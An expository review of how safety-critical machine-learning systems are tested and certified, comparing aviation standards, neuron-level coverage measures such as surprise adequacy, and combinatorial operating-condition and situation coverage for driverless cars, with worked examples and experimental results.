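Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation in 2019. In April 2021 they published a gap analysis, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems against a typical machine learning development process. According to the notice for EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), the purpose is to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

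In *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the trade journalist Graham Warwick summarised the conclusion that existing standards are inadequate for certifying artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems and that the industry needs new ways to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues' list of these standards includes ARP4754 for developing aircraft systems, ARP4761 for assessing their safety, DO-178C for airborne software, DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware, and DO-278A and ED-153 for air traffic management.

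The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), compares three assumptions behind the existing approach with what happens in machine learning.

| Existing approach | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Engineers specify behaviour in requirements and models | Behaviour comes from data |
| People design software and hardware that other people can understand and audit | People cannot directly understand the design of a trained model |
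| Source code traces back to functional requirements | A machine produces the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs |

Code coverage can expose code that nobody asked for, but it cannot expose unintended behaviour in a neural network, because no separate lines of code correspond to that behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that such behaviour can arise from gaps in the training data, and the existing standards provide no way to judge whether those data are sufficient. The standards also do not address the uncertainty in a network's outputs, which engineers have to account for when they connect the network to conventional equipment.

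*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) separately analysed ARP4754B, ARP4761A, DO-178C and DO-254 and also concluded that they do not apply directly to machine learning. Its reasons are similar: data specify the behaviour, the models are uncertain, and inspecting a network's internal workings reveals too little about what it will do.

### The part that is still ordinary code

Much of an autonomous system is conventional software, and existing coverage measures still work there. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that DO-178C applies without modification to the parts around a neural network, such as the operating system and hardware drivers. SAE International and EUROCAE take the same position and are writing a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for the learned parts only. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) lists the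 standard for publication at the end of 2026.

This conventional code matters for safety. When engineers measured coverage on the HETE-2 satellite, they found error-handling code that their tests had never run. A driverless car needs similar code to handle failed sensors and to hand control to a person. MC/DC is well suited to logic like Uber's braking limit and one-second delay. If a programmer had typed the wrong limit, tests based on the requirements could have caught it.

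Dmitriev and colleagues go further, arguing that even a neural network can meet every DO-178C objective at level D, where the worst effect of a failure is minor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show that one network complies with the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe this small network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

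This is a success for the existing process, but it is little evidence for or against code coverage, because level D does not require any. A single input to a network might be enough to achieve even the statement coverage required at level C. A network that detects pedestrians for a driverless car would not belong at level D, because its failures can kill people.

The Tempe crash also shows that the old coverage measures have limits even for ordinary code. Discarding an object's earlier positions and delaying the brakes were explicit design rules, which engineers could have covered with conventional tests. A high coverage score would have been good evidence that the tests had run those rules, but no evidence that the rules were safe. A score for the whole car would be even less informative if it included the code that runs the neural networks, because tests cover all of those lines almost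 at once, which raises the total.

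## Coverage measured inside neural networks

A single image can run all of a neural network's code, so researchers began to measure coverage of the neurons instead. They proposed most of these measures in 2017 and 2018, and other teams tested them over the next four years. The results were mostly disappointing, but one measure, which compares each test with the training data, did better than the rest.

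### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t on at least one test. For a test suite T and a network with the set of neurons N:

neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on test x, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". The formula in the original paper mistakenly has "for all x" instead of "for some x". That version would count a neuron only if every test activated it, so adding tests could never raise the score. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network version of statement coverage.

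A network with two inputs and three neurons shows how weak the measure can be. A neuron outputs 0 whenever its total is negative, as in many modern networks.

| Neuron | Total | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 − x2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | x2 − x1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | x1 + x2 − 1 | 0 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the first test activates A and the second activates B and C, so the two tests reach 100% neuron coverage. But these neurons can be on or off in six combinations, and the tests produce only two. Neither test activates A and C together, as (2, 0) would. If a later layer gave a wrong answer in that case, the tests would miss it.

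In larger networks, the score depends heavily on the threshold. Pei and colleagues scaled outputs to run from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.75. Ten random tests then covered no more than 34% of the neurons in any network, and only 2.5% to 3.9% in three networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. But their test generator took only about 12 seconds to reach 100% on the steering networks, starting from 12 images, when they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Sun, Huang and colleagues also say in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few training images can be enough for 100%.

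*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage in ten networks with 5 to 54 layers. For the deepest network, neuron coverage was 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9, with the same test images. For a seven-layer network, it fell only from 82.56% to 64.34%. The deeper network therefore looks better tested than the seven-layer one at 0.3 and much worse tested at 0.9. Li and colleagues conclude that coverage falls as networks get deeper, but their figures don't show this consistently. At a threshold of 0.3, coverage was 54.76% for a five-layer network and 82.56% for a seven-layer network of the same type.

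### Counting ranges and the most active neurons

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. They then divide the range between the two into k equal sections and count the sections that tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

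Two more measures count outputs outside the range. Let U be the set of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training output, and L the set that some test pushes below their lowest:

boundary coverage = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|)

strong activation coverage = |U| / |N|

The fourth measure, top-k coverage, is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

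Suppose the training data for the three-neuron network included every pair of inputs between 0 and 2. The outputs of A and B would then range from 0 to 2, and the output of C from 0 to 3. The two tests that gave 100% neuron coverage would score much lower on the new measures.

| Measure | Score of the two tests | A test that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 10-section | 6 of 30 sections (20%) | (2, 0), which brings A to 2 |
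| 1,000-section | 6 of 3,000 sections (0.2%) | Almost any new test |
| Boundary | 0 of 6 regions | (3, 0), which brings A to 3 |
| Strong activation | 0 of 3 neurons | (3, 0) |
| Top-1 | 2 of 3 neurons (67%) | (0, 1), where B is the most active |

One test can reach at most one section per neuron, so full k-multisection coverage needs at least k tests. This makes it much harder to achieve than neuron coverage. It still treats every neuron separately, so it doesn't measure which neurons have been active together.

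For these three neurons, boundary coverage can never exceed 50%. None of them can output less than 0, which is already their lowest training output, so three of the six regions are unreachable. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) seem to have had a similar result in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. On a steering network called Dave-2, boundary coverage was half of strong activation coverage with every set of images they tried. By the formulas above, this means that no image pushed any neuron below its lowest training output.

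Ma and colleagues also counted combinations of active neurons. For each image, they listed the k most active neurons in every layer, and then they counted the different lists. In VGG-19, a large image classifier, 5,000 images produced 4,999 different lists even with k = 1. Testers learn little more from such a count than how many images they have, because hardly any images share a list.

### Sign-sign coverage

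Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, which requires evidence that each condition in a program can change a decision on its own. In their version, the decision is a neuron and its conditions are the neurons in the layer before. A neuron's sign is negative if its total is below 0, and positive otherwise. Two tests cover a pair of neurons (i, j) in neighbouring layers if:

- the sign of i differs between the two tests;
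- every other neuron in i's layer keeps its sign;
- the sign of j differs between the two tests.

Sign-sign coverage is the share of such pairs that the test suite covers. Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs, so there is far more to cover than with neuron coverage.

The paper illustrates the definition with a small network in which P, Q and R feed into S. The tests are (0.1, 0) and (0, −1).

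| Neuron | Total in the first test | Total in the second test | Sign changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 4x1 + x2 | 0.4 | −1 | Yes |
| Q = −2x2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| R = x2 − x1 | −0.1 | −1 | No |
| S = 2P − 7Q + R | 0.8 | −14 | Yes |

The total for S is calculated from the outputs of P, Q and R, with negative totals replaced by 0. The two tests cover the pair (P, S), which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that P independently affects the sign of S. But in this example, S became negative because Q rose from 0 to 2, not because P changed. If only P had changed, S would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive.

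The strict form of MC/DC avoids this problem because a condition that stays true has not changed, whereas a neuron can keep its sign while its output changes a great deal. Sun and colleagues address the size of changes in three companion measures, but a high sign-sign score alone is weaker evidence of cause and effect than its resemblance to MC/DC suggests.

Tests generated to raise these coverage measures reportedly exposed adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person would barely notice but that alter the network's answer. This shows that the search can find errors, but showing that coverage helped would require comparing the search with an equally long one that ignored coverage.

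### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo start from the idea that a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike its training data. They record the outputs of a chosen set of neurons for each input and call this list of numbers an activation trace. An input is surprising if its trace lies far from the traces of the training data. They define two ways to measure surprise.

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one:

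f(x) = (1/m) × the sum of K(a(x) − a(x_i)) over m training inputs

surprise(x) = −log f(x)

Here a(x) is the trace of input x, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces are the same. An input whose trace is close to many others has a high f and therefore low surprise.

The distance-based version is for networks that sort inputs into classes. If the network calls an image a cat, the tester finds the nearest training trace that the network also calls a cat, and then the nearest trace to that one from any other class:

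surprise(x) = (distance from the new image to the training cat) / (distance from the training cat to the other class)

With distances of 3 and 6, the surprise is 0.5. An image at a distance of 9 from the same training cat would have a surprise of 1.5. Steering angles do not fall into classes, so Kim and colleagues used only the likelihood-based version for driving networks.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit into equal buckets, usually 1,000, and measures the share of buckets that contain at least one test. The limit matters because an input can be surprising but irrelevant, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to a network that classifies animals.

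Even on the standard, unaltered test images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, the networks were less accurate on images that ranked as more surprising. On Dave-2, 5,614 ordinary road images filled 30% of the buckets. Adding 2,100 images with changed lighting or black rectangles raised this to 76%, while neuron coverage rose only from 79.55% to 83.14%.

The result can depend on which layer the trace comes from. Kim and colleagues tested how well surprise separated ordinary digits from adversarial ones, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing. For one type of attack, likelihood-based surprise scored 99.61% with one layer and 37.96% with the last hidden layer.

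### Whether higher coverage means more errors found

Ma and colleagues supported their measures by adding adversarial images to standard test sets and showing that coverage rose. On a small digit-recognising network, for example, 10,000-section coverage rose from 39.7% to 52.3%. But the added images also doubled the test set from 10,000 to 20,000 images, which should raise coverage anyway.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of adding adversarial and ordinary images to an image classifier's test set. The initial 5,000 ordinary images reached 58.53% of sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

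They then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of network and data. Each set was a random mixture of ordinary and altered images (or sound recordings, for one speech network). They reasoned that if a coverage measure indicates how well a test set finds errors, it should rise with the share of altered inputs. The nine combinations, with several ways of altering the inputs, gave 29 cases. The table shows the rank correlations between coverage and the share of altered inputs for sets of 1,000 inputs, where 1 means that the two always rise together and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

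| Measure | Cases with a correlation of at least 0.4 | Range on two driving networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 of 29 | −0.86 to 0.27 |
| Top-3 | 2 of 29 | −0.98 to 0.12 |
| 1,000-section | 1 of 29 | −0.99 to −0.03 |
| Boundary | 3 of 29 | −0.67 to 0.79 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 | −0.65 to 0.81 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 13 of 29 | 0.71 to 0.99 |

The negative correlations are the strongest evidence against these coverage measures. In the Java experiments, holding test suite size fixed reduced the variation in coverage, which may have hidden a real benefit. The same effect could explain a weak correlation here, but not one of −0.99, where test sets with more altered images consistently had lower coverage.

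The share of altered images is an imperfect stand-in for finding errors, because some altered images do not fool the network. Chen and colleagues also counted the inputs that the networks got wrong, and again the five measures based on neuron outputs were generally at most weakly related to that count.

Boundary and strong activation coverage may respond mainly to how much an image has changed. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, one attack raised VGG-19's boundary coverage from 2.8% to 8.7%, while another, which makes its changes as small as possible, raised it only to 2.9%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern and gave the same explanation.

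Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better, particularly on the driving networks, but its results were sensitive to the upper limit on surprise. Chen and colleagues had set that limit at the highest surprise of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations for one classifier, which had ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, fell to between −0.86 and −0.83. Testers are supposed to use the limit to exclude irrelevant images, but they have no established way to set it.

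The evidence on driving is also narrow. The two driving networks, Dave-2 and Chauffeur, have fewer than 2,000 neurons each by Kim and colleagues' count, and they only predict steering angles. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues adds nothing to this evidence, because it used handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs. None of these experiments shows how the measures behave on the much larger networks that a commercial driverless car might use.

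### Choosing tests instead of judging them

Defenders of these measures can reply that coverage is more useful for choosing tests than for judging a finished test suite. That was true of the Java programs, where tests chosen to raise coverage found more faults than tests chosen at random.

Pei and colleagues offer some support for this. Their test generator looks for images on which similar networks disagree, and they ran it with and without a reward for activating new neurons. In one run on handwritten digits, the reward made the images more varied but reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. The average total change in pixel values from the original image rose from 237.9 to 283.3. They consider the greater variety worth having fewer disagreements, because many disagreements can come from the same weakness. However, they measured variety in the pixels and did not show that the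 extra variety exposed more weaknesses.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea more directly by repeating and extending an earlier study. They rotated, blurred or otherwise changed training images and kept those the network got wrong. They retrained some networks on images that had raised coverage and others on images that had not. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures, most of which tested resistance to adversarial images. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so the experiment does not rule out a small benefit.

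They also compared a coverage-driven test generator with two gradient-based methods, which use the network's weights to calculate the pixel changes most likely to cause an error. The gradient-based methods caused errors significantly more often. This is expected because they aim directly at errors, while the coverage-driven generator aims at new neuron activity. An earlier experiment by Harel-Canada and others (2020), which Yang and colleagues summarise, is more informative because it changed only the goal. When the researchers added a reward for higher neuron coverage to a gradient-based method, it became worse at producing adversarial examples.

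The coverage-driven method may still find a different kind of error. Retraining networks on gradient-based examples did not repair the failures found by the coverage-driven method, and made the networks more likely to fail on such images. The failures remained even when Yang and colleagues limited the coverage-driven method to changes such as brightness and noise, so they are not explained by rotation and blurring, which gradient-based methods cannot perform. But Yang and colleagues did not compare the method with a generator that made the same random changes and ignored coverage, so it is unclear whether coverage was responsible.

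Testers may also want to pick the most useful images from a large collection, because labelling them all is expensive. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that ranking tests by the existing coverage measures was neither effective nor efficient. That paper promotes a rival method, so its comparison deserves some caution. But *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022), which presents a tool for calculating these measures, also concludes that many of them are insensitive to how varied a test suite is and how well it finds defects.

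Kim and colleagues tested whether surprise could help choose images for retraining. They drew 100 altered images at random, either from the full range of surprise or only from the lowest quarter, half or three-quarters of it. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. In one of these, retraining on images from the full range gave 28.69% accuracy on adversarial digits, against 15.60% with images from the lowest quarter. Drawing at random from the full range is almost the same as ignoring surprise, so the experiment shows that retraining only on unsurprising images is a mistake, but not that choosing by surprise is better than choosing at random.

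### Gaps that the training data and the tests share

Even a measure that predicted errors well on these data sets could miss a whole type of situation. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the tests have the same biases as the training data. If no training image showed a person in a wheelchair, the network may have no neuron that responds to wheelchairs, and tests without wheelchairs could then cover every neuron. Similarly, if a requirement is missing from a program, tests could cover all of its code without checking that requirement.

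Surprise adequacy deals with part of this problem. If a tester has a picture of a wheelchair, its trace may lie far from the training data, which marks the picture as worth testing. But if nobody has collected such a picture, the tester sees only some empty buckets at the high end of the range and cannot tell from them whether a wheelchair, a snowstorm or a broken camera would fill them.

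## Coverage of combinations of operating conditions

Testers can also measure coverage without looking at a network's neurons. They list the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), divide each into a few values, remove combinations that cannot occur, and count how many of the remaining combinations appear in at least one test. Leaving dark roads out of the tests lowers this count even when the network has no neuron that responds to darkness.

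### Listing the conditions

Testers can start from the list of conditions in a published taxonomy, such as the British specification BSI PAS 1883 or the international standard ISO 34503. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how ISO 34503 sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. At the crossing in the first section, the road surface is scenery, light and rain are environmental conditions, and the crossing vehicle is a dynamic element. The car itself chooses the planned manoeuvre, so a tester who lists only the surroundings could easily leave it out.

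ISO 34503 is written in ordinary language, which test software cannot check. Skoglund and colleagues turned its categories into a machine-readable template. In their example, lanes must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the software rejects any width outside that range. A template can also link conditions, for instance by requiring lanes wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes trucks.

Links like this remove combinations that cannot occur. The crossing has 1,048,576 combinations of ten values, and 65,536 of them pair heavy rain with a dry road. If testers left those in, no test suite could reach 100% coverage. Removing too many combinations is more dangerous. If testers assume that no bicycle travels at 60 km/h, the coverage report will not show that the tests omit a cyclist racing downhill.

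Testers can rarely run all the remaining combinations, so they count smaller ones. *t*-way coverage looks at the values of any t conditions at a time. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as:

t-way coverage = (valid t-way combinations that appear in the tests) / (all valid t-way combinations)

### How few tests can cover every pair

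Three conditions with two values each have eight full combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values.

| Test | Light | Road | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | car |
| 2 | day | wet | lorry |
| 3 | night | dry | lorry |
| 4 | night | wet | car |

Each test covers three pairs, and together they cover all 12. A set of tests that includes every t-way combination is called a covering array. This array has no test with a lorry on a wet road at night, so it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

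The savings grow with the number of conditions. The crossing's ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 if every combination is possible. On the same assumption, the 120 groups of three conditions have 64 combinations each, for a total of 7,680. A single test gives every condition a value, so it covers 45 of the 720 two-way combinations and 120 of the 7,680 three-way combinations.

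Covering all the pairs takes at least 16 tests, because light and rain alone have 16 combinations and each test can include only one of them. The true minimum is higher, but it was still unknown when Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues compiled the best results for arrays of this size in *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (2010).

| t | Combinations to cover | Proven lower limit on tests | Smallest array known in 2010 | Time at ten seconds per test |
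|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 19 | 24 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 7,680 | 76 | 112 | 19 minutes |
| 4 | 53,760 | 304 | 508 | 1.4 hours |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,216 | 2,044 | 5.7 hours |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,864 | 11,197 | 31 hours |

Even the six-way array uses only about 1% of the million full combinations, which would take four months to run.

Testers can also choose tests without an array. If they picked values at random, with each value equally likely, 24 tests would cover about 79% of the pairs on average. Ordinary driving would cover fewer, because most trips repeat the same common conditions. NIST suggests that for tests of a complete system it may be more practical to measure the coverage of existing tests, and it offers a tool that lists the missing combinations.

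### Why NIST stops at six

The case for testing small combinations rests on failure data that NIST began collecting in 1999, when its researchers started counting how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each software failure. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most failures needed only one or two conditions, and progressively fewer needed three or more. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, roughly 40% of the failures needed only one value, such as a file name that was too long. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that in thousands of failure reports, all or nearly all failures involved no more than six variables.

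If no failure needs more than t conditions, a suite with full t-way coverage includes every combination that can trigger a failure. NIST calls testing at four-way to six-way strength "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that such testing cannot guarantee finding every defect. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, which summarises six studies, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". The data are also subject to selection bias, because a failure that needs eight conditions would be rare and hard to reproduce, so engineers are less likely to diagnose it and count its causes.

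The same limit may not hold for learned perception. Conventional programs make most of their decisions on very few conditions, as the count of expressions in airborne software showed, which plausibly explains why few conditions are enough to trigger a failure. A vision network has no such expressions, and each of its outputs can depend on thousands of pixels.

A network can also fail on one image and succeed on another with the same combination of values. The lighter and darker images that made one network steer in opposite directions could both count as "day" in the crossing table, so one test per combination would show very little. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lets testers require several tests for each combination of ranges, but they still have to decide how many.

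NIST counts four factors in the fatal crash involving a white lorry against a bright sky. That is within the limit of six, but it is only one crash. NIST also quotes a 2023 study by Klück and others that compared ways to test automated driving functions. Three-way combinatorial testing found every type of fault on their list, while random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment. A 2022 study by Birkemeyer and others found that choosing tests by interaction coverage greatly reduced the effort and caught no fewer planted faults. Both results favour combinatorial testing for driver assistance and driving functions. Neither shows how many conditions must combine before a trained network misses a pedestrian. Finding that out would require a count like NIST's for the failures of such networks.

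### Comparing training data with the conditions of use

NIST (2022) wants developers to show that their tests cover the real conditions a system may meet. For a learned component, it is also worth knowing whether the training data covered them. Set difference coverage answers this by counting the combinations that occur in use but not in training:

set difference coverage = (t-way combinations in use but not in training) / (t-way combinations in use)

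Suppose recordings from the city where the car will drive contain 500 of the crossing's 720 pairs, and the training images contain 480 of those. The training images are missing 20 of the 500 pairs, so the result is 20/500, or 4%. Unlike with ordinary coverage, a lower figure is better. Developers can use the list of missing pairs to decide what to collect next, such as images of icy roads at dusk.

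The comparison counts only combinations that have occurred, so it avoids arguments about which ones are possible but misses any that the recordings have not yet captured. It also requires someone to label every image with its conditions. A single training image of an icy road at dusk is enough to remove that pair of conditions from the list.

*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) credits the measure to Lanus and others, who found that data sets with greater coverage produced better models. Larger data sets usually cover more combinations, so the finding matters most when comparing data sets of the same size.

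### A perfect score from nine tests

Some developers count each condition separately, which is easier but much less informative. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Shekar and Arab (2025) ran 1,024 simulated tests of the autopilot that comes with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They divided each of five parameters into bins (ranges or steps).

| Parameter | Bins | Bins tested |
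|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 7 | 7 |
| Pedestrian's or cyclist's speed | 5 | 5 |
| Angle of approach | 8 | 8 |
| Initial distance | 9 | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 6 | 6 |

Shekar and Arab's index averages the five percentages, so the score was 100%. They describe this as comprehensive exploration of the parameter space. But the bins form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 tests can cover at most 6.8% of them. The paper reports that half of the tests involved another vehicle instead of a pedestrian or cyclist. If those tests had no pedestrian speed to vary, the maximum falls to 3.4%.

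Nine tests, one for each initial distance, could have earned the same perfect score as long as the other values also changed from test to test. The bins form 485 pairs, and nine tests can cover at most 90 of them, or 19%. In the paper, scenarios written by hand scored 68% on the index, but adding at most nine tests would have raised that to 100%.

Shekar and Arab also report covering 87% of "critical" combinations. This figure would be more useful if they listed those combinations or said how many there are. Their example of a critical combination is high speed with a short time to collision, but time to collision is not one of the five parameters. The autopilot crashed in 127 of the 1,024 tests, which the coverage score does not reflect.

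*WM-Cov* (2026) combines the two kinds of count because driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour:

coverage = α × (weighted average for single conditions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of chosen pairs)

Here α is between 0 and 1. The nine tests would score at most 59% with α = 0.5, which is less misleading than 100%, and at most 92% with α = 0.9. Two developers who choose different values of α can therefore report very different scores for the same tests, so it is better to report single-condition and pairwise coverage separately.

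### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

The example of dogs and cats showed that tests in the wrong proportions give the wrong failure rate. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing ignores how often each condition occurs in real use. In an array for the crossing, about a quarter of the tests have an icy road, even if only 2% of real crossings do.

His solution is to attach a probability to each combination of conditions. For the crossing, that would take over a million probabilities, which nobody could estimate one by one. Testers instead specify how often each value occurs, which takes only 40 figures. They also describe how the conditions depend on one another, for instance that there are fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates the remaining probabilities.

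Testers can use this model to draw a representative set of new tests or to reweight old results, for instance by giving tests in icy conditions less weight. Reweighting works fully only if the old tests cover every combination that has more than a negligible chance of occurring, because an untested combination has no results to reweight.

Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of representative tests, n:

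n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate, and p is the rate the developers expect, which he sets at half of p₀. The values of z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks the testers accept of rejecting a good system or passing a bad one. If both risks are 5%, each z is 1.645, and a p₀ of 1% requires about 3,130 tests. A p₀ of one in a million requires about 32 million, which would take ten years at ten seconds per test. The 24 tests that cover every pair at the crossing are far too few to show that the failure rate is below either limit.

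But an average weighted by frequency can hide a serious failure. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to overlook at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It overlooks light-skinned people at a hundredth of that rate and dark-skinned people at twice that rate. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, and the system passes. Wiesbrock therefore argues that the system should meet the limit for each group separately.

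Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If a pair of conditions occurs at one crossing in 100,000, a representative sample of 3,130 tests has about a 97% chance of missing it, while a covering array always includes it. Testers therefore need both approaches. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a partial compromise, in which testers choose combinations of ranges from an array and then draw exact values within each range, often according to how common they are on real roads. This makes the values within each range more realistic, but the array still determines how often each range appears.

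Reliable probabilities may also be hard to find. Wiesbrock could look up the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, but it is much harder to find out how often a half-hidden motorcycle approaches an icy crossing at dusk.

### Where to divide the values

Coverage also depends on how finely testers divide each condition. Suppose 24 tests cover all 720 pairs at the crossing, and the testers then split every value in two. Each condition now has eight values, which makes 45 × 64 = 2,880 pairs. The same tests can cover at most 24 × 45 = 1,080 of them, so coverage falls from 100% to 37.5% or less, even though the tests and the car are unchanged.

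Failures can also occur near the edge of a range. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* therefore calls for tests at both ends of each range and at any point inside it where safety changes abruptly, such as the one Uber's braking limit created.

Wiesbrock suggests dividing the conditions into classes until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each one. He concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. They would need to know a great deal about the failure rates that the tests are meant to measure.

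Industry has the same difficulty. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, describes a method that generates variations of a scenario from real driving data. Practitioners considered it highly relevant but found it hard to set a coverage target or work out how much coverage was achievable.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Testing all 1,048,576 combinations at the crossing might still miss a white lorry against a bright sky, because the table lists "lorry" and "day" but not the lorry's colour or the sky's brightness. A simulator that always drew a red lorry would still give 100% ten-way coverage. The table also describes only a single moment. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that testers can use combinatorial methods for the fixed parts of a scenario, such as the road layout, but cannot cover every way events may unfold.

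Skoglund and colleagues distinguish restrictive ODDs, which include only the conditions developers list, from permissive ODDs, which include every condition developers do not exclude. If the developers do not mention snow, a restrictive ODD excludes it, and the car must recognise snow and avoid driving in it. Under a permissive ODD, the car may drive in snow even though no test has included it, and its coverage score can still be 100%.

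## Coverage of situations and scenarios

A table of operating conditions leaves out how events unfold, so researchers have proposed two other kinds of coverage measure. Situation coverage counts the starting states and encounters that tests have included, and scenario coverage counts the sequences of events.

### The case for situation coverage

Alexander and colleagues opened their 2015 proposal for situation coverage with two imaginary courier robots. One overreacts to an ice-cream van with something on its roof that looks like a weapon, and crashes through a garden fence. The other leaves an icy road to avoid a pile-up, predicting that it will stop on the grass before it reaches a crowd of children. But the grass is covered in snow, which the robot's makers never considered, so it slides towards the children with its brakes locked.

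Testing every requirement might not have exposed either problem. Most of the difficult situations a robot encounters have little to do with its job, so engineers who write requirements for delivering parcels can easily overlook them. Experience with human drivers or earlier software doesn't help much either, because these robots resemble neither.

Alexander and colleagues list a robot's possible surroundings without deriving them from its requirements. They use only the top-level safety requirements, such as not hitting people, as the test oracle. A robot that meets every detailed requirement but hits a child in snow fails the test, which shows that the detailed requirements were wrong.

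The testers could also forget snow. Alexander and colleagues think testers are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes, because listing terrain, weather and road users is a very indirect way of writing tests. This is plausible, but they give no evidence for it, and a team that works where it never snows could leave snow out of both documents.

To build the measure, testers choose features, divide them into types and decide which combinations to count, as with the 60 boxes for junctions and road users in the first section. They also choose between two scales. Macro coverage counts what is on the map, so testers can calculate it before running any tests. Micro coverage follows the stricter rule from the first section and counts only what the robot deals with during the run. It is harder to achieve because testers have to predict from the starting conditions what will happen during a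 run.

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a computer generating tests only to meet coverage criteria may produce a collection of easy ones, each with one new element and nothing to challenge the robot. They are also unsure how long a test should last. A test of a requirement can end once the robot has had time to respond, but a situation has no natural end.

Alexander and colleagues mainly doubt the uniformity hypothesis behind the boxes, which testers need a theory to justify. Testers could base one on past accidents, a general model of how robots make decisions, or a systematic breakdown of the environment. Alexander and colleagues don't supply one, and they say nobody should rely on situation coverage alone. They point out that the explicit rationale for MC/DC is "extremely flimsy" too, and that aviation can justify using it only as part of a broader safety effort.

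### Experiments with planted faults

Alexander and his co-authors have since planted faults in the software of simulated cars to see whether coverage-based testing finds them better than random testing does. In three studies, coverage-based testing has shown no clear advantage.

Hawkins and Alexander used a simple road network with parked and moving cars, in which the test car had to find its way to a target. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the car's starting point to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 combinations, or cells. In the coverage-based method, a program generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The random method ran every map it generated until it had used the same computing time. They ran each map seven times, with a different planted fault each time, and repeated the whole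 experiment five times.

On average, the coverage-based method filled about 170 cells (80%). The random method ran 218 maps and filled about 78 cells (36%). Both methods found all seven faults. The average coverage-based map revealed 5.05 faults, compared with 4.50 for the average random map.

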